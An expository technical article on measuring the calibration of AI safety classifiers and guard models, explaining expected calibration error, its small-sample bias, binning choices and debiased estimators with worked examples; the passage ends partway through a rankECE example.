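# How many labeled examples a trustworthy calibration estimate for a safety classifier needs

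## What it means for a safety classifier to be calibrated

A safety classifier is a model that takes a message, a chatbot's response or an AI agent's action and returns a number between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the item is harmful. Companies use these classifiers to filter what goes into and out of chatbots, and to select items for human review. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often items are harmful, so that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful. Checking this requires labeling a sample of items and comparing the labels with the scores. People use "calibrated" for several different claims, and the number of labels needed depends a good deal on which claim is being checked.

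Suppose a moderation team sends every message that scores above 0.7 to human reviewers. On a typical day, this sends them 1,000 messages with an average score of 0.85. If the classifier is calibrated, about 850 of those messages will be harmful. If only 300 are, the reviewers will spend most of their time on false alarms, and automatically blocking the messages instead would have blocked 700 harmless ones.

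The same problem occurs in medicine. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In data on 2 million British patients, the two were almost equally good at telling higher-risk from lower-risk people, but one overestimated the risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the model that overestimated risk would select 206.

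### The score, the base rate and the calibration curve

Write X for an item, f(X) for the score the classifier gives it, and Y for the truth, with Y = 1 if the item is harmful and Y = 0 if it is not. The score f(X) is the harmful-class score. The base rate is the share of harmful items in the population on which the classifier runs. The calibration curve gives, for each possible score p, the true share of harmful items among all those with that score, written E[Y | f(X) = p]. A perfectly calibrated classifier satisfies

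E[Y | f(X) = p] = p

for every score p that it produces, which is the condition Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, take as their starting point. On a plot with the score along the bottom and the share of harmful items up the side, the curve of such a classifier is the diagonal.

The calibration curve depends on the population as well as the classifier. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a medical model built where a disease is common will tend to overestimate risk where it is rarer. Similarly, a safety classifier tuned on a benchmark where half the messages are harmful will tend to overestimate the probability of harm in traffic where one message in a hundred is harmful.

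### Ranking and accuracy are different properties

A classifier can put every harmful item above every harmless one and still give probabilities that are badly off. It can also be perfectly calibrated and useless. Take 100 messages, of which 20 are harmful, and three classifiers that flag anything above 0.5:

| Classifier | Score on the 20 harmful | Score on the 80 harmless | Ranking | Accuracy | Average gap between score and truth |
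|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | none | 80% | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | perfect | 100% | 0.40 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | perfect | 80% | 0.30 |

Classifier A gives every message a score of 0.2, the base rate. It is calibrated, since 20% of those messages are harmful, but its scores don't help a reviewer decide which messages to check first. B makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5, but it is poorly calibrated because all the messages it scores 0.6 are harmful and none of those it scores 0.4 are. C halves B's scores, which keeps the ranking and shrinks the calibration gap but lowers accuracy, because no message scores above 0.5 any more.

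Among real guard models (language models fine-tuned to moderate conversations), better ranking also doesn't guarantee better calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen of them and measured ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B reached 0.90 and Llama Guard 3 only 0.58, but Llama Guard 3 had the smaller average calibration gap, 0.077 against 0.120. Low calibration error doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the ranked models but missed 54% of the harmful items.

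### Where a guard model's probability comes from

A guard model usually answers in words, so its probability takes an extra step to extract. Before a language model produces its next token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw number called a logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep the logits of the two possible verdicts, discard the rest, and rescale so that the two probabilities add up to 1:

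P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

With logits of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe", this comes to 0.82. Only the difference between the two logits matters.

The rescaling guarantees only that the score is between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve datasets and found that several made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, well above the rate at which they were right. Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides the logits by a constant before the rescaling. A temperature of 3 turns the 0.82 above into 0.62. Hu fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose models, got values between 2.7 and 9.0, and cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This changed no decisions and left the ranking of items the same, which shows that calibration is a separate property from both.

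LLaDA-Guard, by Lek and colleagues, gets its probability differently. It compares how likely the text is under the labels "safe" and "unsafe", then converts the ratio into a probability by assuming that the two classes are equally common. If harmful messages are rarer than that, the score is too high even when the ratio is exactly right. A score of 0.9 means that the text is nine times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe". If one message in a hundred is harmful, the odds of harm before seeing the text are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by nine gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%.

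Outsiders have less information about the calibration of closed services. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation tools out of their study because the scores could not be read directly as probabilities. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* describes the newer scores as calibrated and says that thresholds set on one model should work very similarly on the next. OpenAI's current developer guide, however, says that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as the underlying model changes. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an AUPRC for each of thirteen categories, from 0.637 to 0.950, but no calibration figure. A customer who wants to rely on a score of 0.7 would have to check it with their own labels.

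### The harmful-class score and confidence

Most published calibration figures for guards concern confidence, the probability the classifier gives to the class it predicts. With two classes, confidence is the larger of p, the harmful-class score, and 1 − p, so it never falls below 0.5. An item with p = 0.02 is classified as harmless with a confidence of 0.98.

When harm is rare, a classifier's confidence can be perfectly calibrated even though its harm scores are not. Suppose 180 of 10,000 messages are harmful. The classifier gives 100 messages a harm score of 0.98, but only 40 of them are harmful. It gives the other 9,900 a score of 0.02, and 140 of them are harmful. Its confidence in its prediction is 0.98 for every message. It makes 60 false alarms and 140 misses, so it is right 98% of the time, which matches its confidence exactly.

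The moderation team with its threshold at 0.7 would receive the 100 messages that scored 0.98, expect 98 of them to be harmful, and find 40. The figure for confidence doesn't show this error because it pools these messages with the 9,900 unflagged ones, where slight underconfidence cancels the gross overconfidence about the 100. Even when the two groups are kept apart, the average gap for the harmful-class score is only about 0.012, because the gap of 0.58 applies to only 1% of the messages. A team that acts on high scores therefore has to look at the high end of the calibration curve.

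The guard evaluations by Liu, Lek and Hu all report calibration error on confidence, so the horizontal axis in Hu's reliability diagrams (plots that estimate the calibration curve from labeled data) begins at 0.5. In the ToxicChat test split that Liu and colleagues used, 362 of 2,853 prompts were toxic, so harmless prompts dominate the average. Llama Guard 3's low calibration error on ToxicChat is therefore weak evidence that its high scores are well calibrated.

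Hu also splits calibration error by the true label. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error is 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. The split reveals when a model flags nearly everything, but it measures which mistakes a model makes more than it measures calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show gaps under this split, because 70% of the items it scores 0.7 are harmful, but the harmful ones taken alone are 100% harmful.

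### Expected calibration error, by hand

The true calibration error is the average gap between score and calibration curve over the whole population. Nobody can observe it directly, because a finite sample rarely holds more than a few items with exactly the same score. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which groups items with similar scores into bins. For each bin b, take the mean score s_b and the observed share of harmful items o_b, and weight the gap by the bin's share of the sample:

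ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − s_b|

where n_b is the number of items in the bin and N the number in the sample. For confidence the formula is the same, with mean confidence in place of mean score and accuracy in place of the share of harmful items.

The scores of twenty labeled messages fall into three bins of equal width. The ten scores in the lowest bin are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.22. The five in the middle bin are 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and the five in the top bin are 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

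| Bin | Messages | Mean score | Harmful | Observed share | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 5 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 5 | 0.84 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.060 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.135.

That ECE is sensitive to individual labels and to the choice of bins. If one of the two harmless messages in the top bin had been harmful, the observed share there would be 0.80, the gap 0.04, and the ECE 0.085. With all twenty messages in a single bin, the mean score is 0.385 and the observed share is 0.35, so the ECE is only 0.035, because scores that are too low at the bottom offset scores that are too high at the top. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, warn about this kind of cancellation, which can bring a badly calibrated model's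 ECE close to zero.

If the team drew many fresh samples of twenty messages and computed the ECE for each, the results would differ. Their variance is the average squared distance from their mean, and the standard error, its square root, is roughly how far a single result typically falls from that mean. The bias is the difference between that mean and the true value. An estimate can have a small standard error and a large bias, so repeated samples can give similar results that are far from the true value.

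The standard error of the observed share o in a bin of n messages is √(o(1 − o)/n). In the top bin that is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or 0.22, so the gap of 0.24 is barely larger than chance alone would often produce. With 500 messages in the bin, a hundred times as many, the standard error would be 0.022, a tenth as large. Narrower bins follow the curve more closely but leave fewer messages in each, which Nixon and colleagues describe as a trade-off between bias and variance. ECE is also biased upward on small samples, because chance gaps in either direction count as miscalibration.

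### Four claims

Someone who says that a classifier is calibrated may be making any of these claims:

1. The average score matches the base rate.
2. The slope is right: the scores are neither too extreme nor too timid.
3. The whole calibration curve is right.
4. The true calibration error is below a stated limit, such as 0.05.

The first three levels follow a hierarchy from clinical research, in which Van Calster and colleagues call them mean, weak and moderate calibration. Their top level, strong calibration, requires the right probability for every possible combination of inputs, and they dismiss it as utopian. A numerical limit is a more practical requirement for a classifier that someone has to approve for use.

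Checking the first claim requires only totals. The scores of the twenty messages add up to 7.7, so the classifier predicted 7.7 harmful messages, and 7 were labeled harmful. The observed-to-expected ratio is 7/7.7, or 0.91, which is fairly close to 1 even though the classifier was off by 0.24 in its top bin.

For the second, an analyst uses logistic regression to regress the labels on the log-odds of the scores, ln(p/(1 − p)). The coefficient is the calibration slope, which should be 1. The intercept should be 0 and shows whether scores are too high or too low overall. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, 75% of examples scored 0.9 are actually positive, as are 25% of those scored 0.1. Van Calster and colleagues describe a heart-disease model, built on 5,677 patients from 18 centers, that had a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck.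 Its predictions for those patients were both too high and too extreme.

The third claim is stronger than one about slope and intercept, because a curve with a good slope and intercept can still bend away from the diagonal in the middle or at one end. A curve that is exactly right would also satisfy the fourth claim, since its error is zero, but no finite sample can establish that a curve is exactly right. People who make the third claim usually have a plot that shows no clear departure from the diagonal, and a small sample can produce such a plot because it is too noisy to reveal one. The fourth claim requires ruling out errors above the limit after allowing for chance, so an ECE of 0.04 on a few hundred labels does not by itself establish a true error below 0.05.

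The number of labels needed depends on which of these claims someone wants to make. Every label helps to estimate an average or a slope, and Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to estimate only those when the dataset is small. A curve needs enough labels in every region of the score, and a random sample of mostly harmless traffic may include almost none above 0.7. The moderation team only needs to know whether the average score of the messages it will review matches the share of them that is harmful. This is the first claim restricted to those messages, so labels on messages scoring below 0.7 don't help.

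## Why binned calibration error reads too high on small test sets

A perfectly calibrated classifier has a true calibration error of zero, but its ECE on a finite test set is almost always above zero. If it scores ten messages at 0.7, seven of them should be harmful on average, but the actual number could easily be six or eight, and ECE counts that gap of 0.1 as miscalibration. The null ECE is the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get on test sets of a given size, so an ECE close to it is not evidence of miscalibration.

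### The noise in one bin

Suppose a bin holds n_b labeled examples from a perfectly calibrated classifier. Example i has score p_i, and its label Y_i equals 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise. The gap between the observed share of harmful items and the mean score is

gap = (1/n_b) × Σ (Y_i − p_i)

Each term Y_i − p_i is zero on average and has variance p_i(1 − p_i), which is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a score of 0.99. If the labels are independent, these variances add up. Dividing the sum by n_b divides its variance by n_b squared, so

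variance of the gap = v / n_b

where v is the mean of p(1 − p) in the bin. With 200 labels in 15 equal-mass bins (bins that hold equal numbers of examples), each bin has about 13. If v is 0.15, the standard error of the gap is √(0.15/13.3), or 0.106.

The gap is about as likely to be positive as negative, so the signed gaps would mostly cancel across many bins, but ECE prevents this by taking absolute values first. For a normally distributed gap centered on zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error. Each of the 15 bins therefore has an average absolute gap of about 0.085, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

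### The null ECE

With n labels in B equal-mass bins, n_b is n/B. If v is about the same in every bin, every bin has the same expected gap, and so does their average:

null ECE ≈ √(2/π) × √(vB/n)

For bins of unequal size, the same steps give √(2/π) × (1/n) × Σ √(n_b v_b). *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) derives a more general version that also allows for real gaps. The simple formula gives a slightly high result when v differs between bins, by about 4% for scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

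With v = 0.15, the null ECE is:

| Equal-mass bins | 200 labels | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 15 | 0.085 | 0.054 | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 30 | 0.120 | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

Solving the formula for n gives n = (2/π) × vB/t², the number of labels needed to bring the null ECE down to a target t. Halving the null ECE therefore takes four times as many labels. With 15 bins, you need about 570 labels for a null ECE of 0.05, 3,600 for 0.02 and 14,300 for 0.01.

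The value of v depends on the classifier. It is 0.167 if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.02 if the classifier outputs only 0.02 or 0.98. At 1,000 labels, that difference lowers the null ECE from 0.038 to 0.014. When harm is rare, v is small because most scores are close to zero, but this doesn't make the calibration estimate for the few high scores any more accurate.

The ECE computed by hand earlier from twenty labeled messages was 0.135. Putting the messages' scores into the formula for unequal bins gives a null ECE of about 0.11. The normal approximation is rough with only five or ten messages in a bin, but 0.135 is still no evidence that the classifier is miscalibrated.

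The standard error of the ECE for a perfectly calibrated classifier is about 0.60 × √(v/n). At 200 labels this is 0.017, so most test sets of that size would give an ECE between 0.07 and 0.10. The standard error does not depend on the number of bins, but the bias grows with the square root of the number of bins. With 15 bins, the bias is about five times the standard error, however many labels there are.

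Calibration error still reads too high if you square the gaps instead of taking absolute values. Chatterjee and Barber calculate the exact average of the squared version for a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread scores and equal-width bins (bins that cover equal ranges of score). It is very close to B/(6n) when each bin has a reasonable number of examples. This is the same vB/n, since v is 1/6 for such scores. With 15 bins and 200 labels, the average is 0.0125, and its square root is 0.11.

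### When there is real miscalibration

The noise adds less to the ECE when the classifier really is miscalibrated. If the true gap in a bin is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.05, chance makes the measured gap bigger about as often as smaller, and the errors average out. They only fail to do so when the true gap is small enough for chance to flip its sign. Gruber and Buettner's formula for the expected ECE covers both cases. With 15 equal-mass bins, v = 0.15 and the same true gap in every bin, it gives:

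| True gap in every bin | Expected ECE, 200 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| 0.02 | 0.086 | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 0.094 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.120 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

At 200 labels, a classifier that is off by 0.05 everywhere has an expected ECE only 0.009 higher than a perfectly calibrated one. That is about half a standard error, so you can hardly tell the two apart with a single test set of this size. You can still detect a classifier that is off by 0.20, but a test set this small isn't enough to confirm that a classifier is well calibrated.

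### What averaging within a bin hides

Cancellation within bins lowers the ECE instead, even with unlimited labels. It hid most of the error when all twenty messages shared one bin. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which half of a model's predictions have a score of 0.45 and half have 0.55. The true rates are 0.05 and 0.95, respectively, so every score is off by 0.40. A bin from one third to two thirds contains all of the predictions, and its mean score and observed rate are both 0.50, so the binned error is zero.

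Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the calibration error and can lower it. They also show that for any set of bins and any classifier whose scores vary continuously, some population has a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

That worst case requires a calibration curve that crosses the diagonal inside every bin. If a classifier's scores are too high throughout a bin, all the gaps in that bin have the same sign, so they don't cancel when averaged. A classifier that overestimates harm at every score would therefore show its full error even with a single bin. Many real classifiers give scores that are too extreme at both ends, so their curves cross the diagonal in the middle, and with narrow bins only the bin containing the crossing understates the error.

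Kumar and colleagues looked for hidden calibration error in an image classifier they had recalibrated on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They used 5,000 images to set equal-mass bins and another 25,000 to measure the error. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Some of this increase may be noise. They measured root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared gap), which noise also raises as bins are added. At v = 0.15 and 25,000 labels, noise alone would raise an uncorrected estimate from 0.02 with 15 bins to about 0.03 with 100.

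Noise pushes the ECE up and averaging within bins pulls it down, so even on average, the ECE can be above or below the true error. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) make this point in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* and then analyze both sources of error together.

### How many bins to use

Futami and Fujisawa assume that the calibration curve has limited steepness, so that the true rate changes by at most L for each unit of score. For B equal-width bins, they show that the two errors add up to no more than

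(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n)

The first term is the error that averaging hides. It shrinks as the bins get narrower, because the curve varies less within each one. The second term is the noise, which scales as √(B/n), like the null ECE. Its constant is nearly four times as large because the bound must hold for any classifier. At 200 labels and 15 bins, the second term is 0.32, while the null ECE with v = 0.15 is 0.085.

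The best number of bins balances the two terms, and it grows as the cube root of n. If a team has eight times as many labels and doubles the number of bins, both terms halve, the first because B has doubled and the second because B/n has fallen to a quarter of what it was. Keeping the old number of bins would have left the first term unchanged, and using eight times as many would have left the second unchanged.

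With n labeled examples, the bound on the total error falls only as n^(−1/3). Halving it takes eight times as many labels, and cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many. For an ordinary average, such as the share of harmful messages in a sample, halving the error takes only four times as many labels, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Futami and Fujisawa argue that binning can't improve on the n^(−1/3) rate even when the calibration curve is very smooth, because replacing each score with its bin's average always adds an error of order 1/B, where B is the number of bins. In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) find the same cube-root rate when the bins are used to correct a classifier's scores, with a squared error that falls as n^(−2/3).

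The cube root of n is about 6 at 200 labels, 10 at 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. The best number of bins also depends on the shape of the calibration curve, which the team is trying to measure, so these values are not recommendations. If the curve never crosses the diagonal, a single bin would be best because extra bins add only noise, but the cube root may give far too few bins for a curve that crosses many times.

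Chatterjee and Barber tried four rules for choosing the number of bins (10, n^(1/3), √n and n/20, where n is the sample size) on simulated data and on four sentiment classifiers. They ran the classifiers on Amazon reviews, drew samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews, and compared each squared binned error with a bias-corrected estimate from 50,000 reviews. Ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers and inconsistently for the other two. With n^(1/3) bins, the estimates for two classifiers were still noticeably biased. With √n bins, the estimates gradually approached the reference value as the sample grew. With n/20 bins, they stayed too high at every sample size.

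The n/20 rule fails because it always leaves about 20 examples in a bin, so the noise in each gap never shrinks. With v = 0.15, the null ECE stays at about 0.07 whether there are 1,000 labels or a million. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) calls this a noise floor and proves that it appears whenever the bins keep getting narrower while the number of examples per bin stays bounded over some range of scores.

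They also warn that the choice of bins is fairly arbitrary and lets an analyst skew the result, intentionally or not, which they find especially worrying where regulators want a common standard. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) originally defined ECE with ten bins, and 15 later became usual. On 1,000 labels with v = 0.15, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE above a limit of 0.035 with 15 bins and below it with 10. A team that reports ECE against a limit should therefore choose the bins before seeing the labels.

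A test set can support more bins when the goal is only to detect miscalibration, because that takes much less data than measuring how large it is. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, studies forecasts of continuous quantities, where the trade-off is the same. In one example, the forecast errors swing back and forth through 50 cycles, and the true calibration error is 0.127. With 50 bins, each bin covers exactly one cycle, so the errors cancel and the binned error is zero. With 5,000 test points, Kipnis calculates that a test can use up to 303 bins while keeping its false-alarm and miss rates to a combined 10%, whereas the cube root of 5,000 is only about 17.

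### Equal-width or equal-mass bins

When scores are skewed, equal-width bins put most examples into a few bins and can't distinguish among the scores within them. Nixon and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to be very confident, so one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins often account for most of the ECE. The remaining bins hold few examples, so their estimates of the gap between confidence and accuracy are noisy. Equal-mass bins each hold about the same number of examples, which makes them narrower where scores cluster.

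How much equal-mass bins help depends on how the gaps are averaged. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions, 900 with a confidence of 0.99 and 100 spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.93. Fifteen equal-width bins put the 900 in the top bin and spread the other 100 over seven more. In a root-mean-square error, each occupied bin adds v_b/n to the squared noise, however few examples it holds, so those seven bins account for most of the noise. The total is about 0.037 with equal-width bins and 0.020 with 15 equal-mass bins. Equal-mass bins have no such advantage for the ordinary ECE, which averages absolute gaps. Its noise is about 0.012 with equal-width bins and 0.013 with equal-mass ones.

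Equal-mass bins can hide calibration errors among a safety classifier's highest scores. With 15 bins, each holds about 7% of the examples. If only 1% of messages score above 0.7, those messages share a bin with many lower-scoring ones, and gaps of opposite sign can cancel. A team that acts on scores above 0.7 should put those messages in a separate bin.

### Simulations with a known answer

The bias of ECE is hard to measure on real data because the true calibration error is unknown. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, instead simulated classifiers whose true error they could calculate. For each of ten real image classifiers, covering four types of neural network and three image datasets, they fitted a smooth distribution to the confidence scores and a smooth curve to accuracy as a function of confidence. These two fits determine the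 simulated classifier's true calibration error exactly. The researchers then drew artificial test sets from the fits, computed the ECE of each, and averaged the results over 1,000 test sets. The bias is that average minus the true error.

Their opening example keeps one network's distribution of confidence scores but makes it perfectly calibrated. Across a million simulated test sets of 200 examples, with 15 equal-width bins, the measured error was consistently well above zero. In other simulations with 200 examples, a measured error of 0.12 could correspond to a true error of 0.05 or 0.08, depending on how the scores were distributed. Even with 5,000 examples, a perfectly calibrated model could still appear off by 0.02. The formula √(B/(6n)) gives a similar value, 0.022, for evenly spread scores and 15 bins.

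In their simulations, Roelofs and colleagues also found that it took more than 10,000 examples to detect a true calibration error of 0.02 at a 5% false alarm rate. With fewer than 500 examples, the error had to exceed 0.10 to be detected reliably.

Equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three datasets. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where confidence scores were less skewed. Roelofs and colleagues used root-mean-square error, where this kind of gain is expected, so their result is weaker evidence for using equal-mass bins with ordinary ECE.

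The bias can also lead people to choose the wrong recalibration method. For each of the ten models, Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods and checked whether the one that scored best on the usual measure, with 15 equal-width bins, also had the lowest true error. It did for 3 of the 10. With their own measure, which uses equal-mass bins and sets the number of bins from the data, the best-scoring method had the lowest true error for 7 models, including those 3. Ten models is a small sample, and the comparison may somewhat favor their measure because it assumes that the real curve always rises with confidence, as do the fitted curves used to calculate the "true" errors.

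These image classifiers date from around 2016, but the statistics still apply. The noise in a bin depends only on the scores and the number of labels, so it is the same for a guard model as for an image classifier with the same scores. The figures don't carry over directly because they describe confidence in the predicted class. A safety team would need to put its own classifier's harmful-class scores into the formula.

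### Comparing test sets of different sizes

The bias depends on n, so ECE values from test sets of different sizes can't be compared directly. Suppose a team measures ECE on 5,000 labels for its old classifier and 500 for its new one. If both are perfectly calibrated, with 15 bins and v = 0.15, the old one will get an ECE of about 0.017 and the new one about 0.054. The new classifier looks three times worse only because it was tested on fewer labels. The same problem arises when a team breaks its results down by language or type of harm, since the smallest groups will tend to have the highest ECE.

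A perfectly calibrated classifier can even get a higher ECE than a miscalibrated one if it is tested on fewer labels. Its expected ECE is 0.085 on 200 labels, while a classifier that is off by 0.05 everywhere gets 0.050 on 10,000. In Gruber and Buettner's simulations of a perfect, a mediocre and a bad model, the ECE of all three fell as the test set grew, and the perfect model's ECE changed most. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) notes that, on little data, the perfect model in this experiment can have a higher error than the mediocre one.

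This bias also distorts before-and-after comparisons, even when both measurements use the same test set. If recalibration removes a gap of 0.10 in every bin, the real improvement is 0.10. Based on the table of expected ECE values above, the measured improvement would be about 0.035 at 200 labels, 0.063 at 1,000 and 0.088 at 10,000. Noise inflates the ECE of the recalibrated classifier more than that of the original, which hides part of the gain. In experiments with real recalibration methods, Gruber and Buettner found that the common calibration measures could substantially overstate or understate the improvement, depending on test set size.

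Cutting the larger test set down to the size of the smaller one makes a comparison fairer if both use the same number of bins. The two values still aren't fully comparable, because v can differ. At 1,000 labels and 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier has a null ECE of 0.022 if v = 0.05 and 0.038 if v = 0.15, so the classifier with more extreme scores looks better calibrated.

Reporting the null ECE next to each result shows readers how much of the measured ECE could be noise, but subtracting the null ECE does not give the true error. At 200 labels, the classifier that is off by 0.05 has an expected ECE of 0.094, and subtracting the null ECE of 0.085 leaves 0.009 instead of 0.05. Squared gaps are easier to correct because noise adds the same v/n_b to the expected squared gap whether the true gap is large or small.

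## Estimators that correct the bias, and what no estimator can do

An analyst can estimate how much noise adds to each squared gap and subtract it. No such correction is exact for absolute gaps. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a classifier that gives every item a score of 0.5. If the true share of harmful items is θ, the classifier's calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. Any particular set of n labels with k harmful items has probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k), so the average result of any estimator is a polynomial in θ. Polynomials are smooth, but |θ − 0.5| has a kink at 0.5, so no estimator can be right on average for every θ. The squared error (θ − 0.5)² is a polynomial, and two labels are enough to estimate it without bias.

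For this reason, much of the work on bias correction concerns the squared calibration error. A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of 0.10. The root-mean-square gap is never smaller than the average absolute gap, so an upper limit on the first is also an upper limit on the second.

### The debiased squared error

The debiased estimator takes scores, labels and a set of bins. From each bin's squared gap, it subtracts the estimated variance of the observed share:

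debiased squared error = Σ (n_b / n) × [(o_b − s_b)² − o_b(1 − o_b)/(n_b − 1)]

The twenty labeled messages from the hand calculation of ECE give:

| Bin | Messages | Squared gap | Estimated variance | Difference | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0178 | −0.0078 | −0.0039 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 5 | 0.0100 | 0.0600 | −0.0500 | −0.0125 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 5 | 0.0576 | 0.0600 | −0.0024 | −0.0006 |

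The total is −0.017, while the uncorrected squared error is 0.022, a root-mean-square gap of 0.15. The gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and an analyst would report zero because a true squared error can't be negative. Replacing negative results with zero brings back a little upward bias.

For a perfectly calibrated classifier and B equal-mass bins, the correction removes the bias of vB/n but not the random variation. After the subtraction, each bin's contribution can be positive or negative, so the contributions largely cancel across bins and leave a standard error of about √(2B) × v/n. With 15 bins, v = 0.15 and 1,000 labels, the correction removes a bias of 0.0023 and leaves a standard error of 0.0008.

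The bias grows with B and the standard error only with √B, and the number of labels needed follows the same pattern. Kumar and colleagues prove that, to estimate a squared error E² to within half its value, a number of labels proportional to B/E² is enough for the plain estimator and √B/E² for the debiased one, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of B. Going from 25 bins to 100 therefore multiplies the number needed by about four for the plain estimator and two for the debiased one. The theorems leave the constants unspecified, so they don't give a specific number of labels.

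They also tested both versions on an image classifier, using 10 or 100 bins for each class. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 samples from 7,000 labeled images and compared the estimates with the calibration error on all 7,000. The debiased estimates were much closer to that error, especially with small samples or many bins.

The proofs assume that every bin holds at least half of an equal share of the population, which equal-width bins often violate when scores are skewed. They also assume that the classifier outputs only B different scores. With more, gaps can still cancel within a bin. When harmful items are rare in a bin, a sample may contain none of them. The bin's estimated variance is then zero and the formula subtracts nothing, even though another sample might have included one. These errors balance out over many samples, but the estimate from a team's single sample can still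 be off.

### The monotonic sweep

Roelofs and colleagues keep the ordinary ECE and limit the noise by using the labels to choose the number of bins. Their method, the monotonic sweep, starts with two equal-mass bins and increases the number one at a time until some bin has a lower share of harmful items than the bin below it. It then computes the ECE with the last number of bins before that happened.

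The method assumes that the true share of harmful items never falls as the score rises, so any observed fall between neighboring bins must be noise and means the bins have become too small. For a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores, the true rates of neighboring bins differ by 1/B, and the standard error of the observed difference is √(2vB/n). The two are equal when B³ = n/(2v), which gives about 15 bins for 1,000 labels and v = 0.15. The sweep usually stops earlier, because a single reversal between any two neighboring bins ends it, but the number of bins still grows roughly as the cube root of n.

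The sweep does not subtract the bias, so its estimate is still too high for a well-calibrated classifier. The excess is smaller than with 15 bins if the sweep stops before reaching 15.

When harmful messages are rare, the sweep can stop almost immediately. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are harmful, with nine among the 100 highest scores and one at position 300 from the bottom. Two bins pass the check because the lower half has one harmful message and the upper half has nine. With three bins, the lowest has one harmful message and the middle has none, so the sweep goes back to two. The 100 highest-scoring messages, which matter most, then share a bin with 400 others. A real dip in the curve, such as one caused by a classifier giving very high scores to harmless medical questions, can also stop the sweep at bins too wide to show the dip.

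### rankECE

Chatterjee and Barber avoid bins altogether. Their estimator, rankECE, sorts the examples by score and takes each one's residual, r = Y − p, the label minus the score. It then multiplies each residual by the next one in the list:

rankECE = (1/n) × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙ₋₁rₙ)

Squaring a single residual would count the randomness of its label as miscalibration. Multiplying the residuals of two different examples with nearly the same score avoids this, because their labels are independent and the noise averages out. If the true rate at that score differs from the score by d, each residual averages d and their product averages d².

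Here is the calculation for six examples, where a label of 1 means harmful:

| Score | Label | Residual | Product with next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.390 |
| 0.65 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.195 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.240 |
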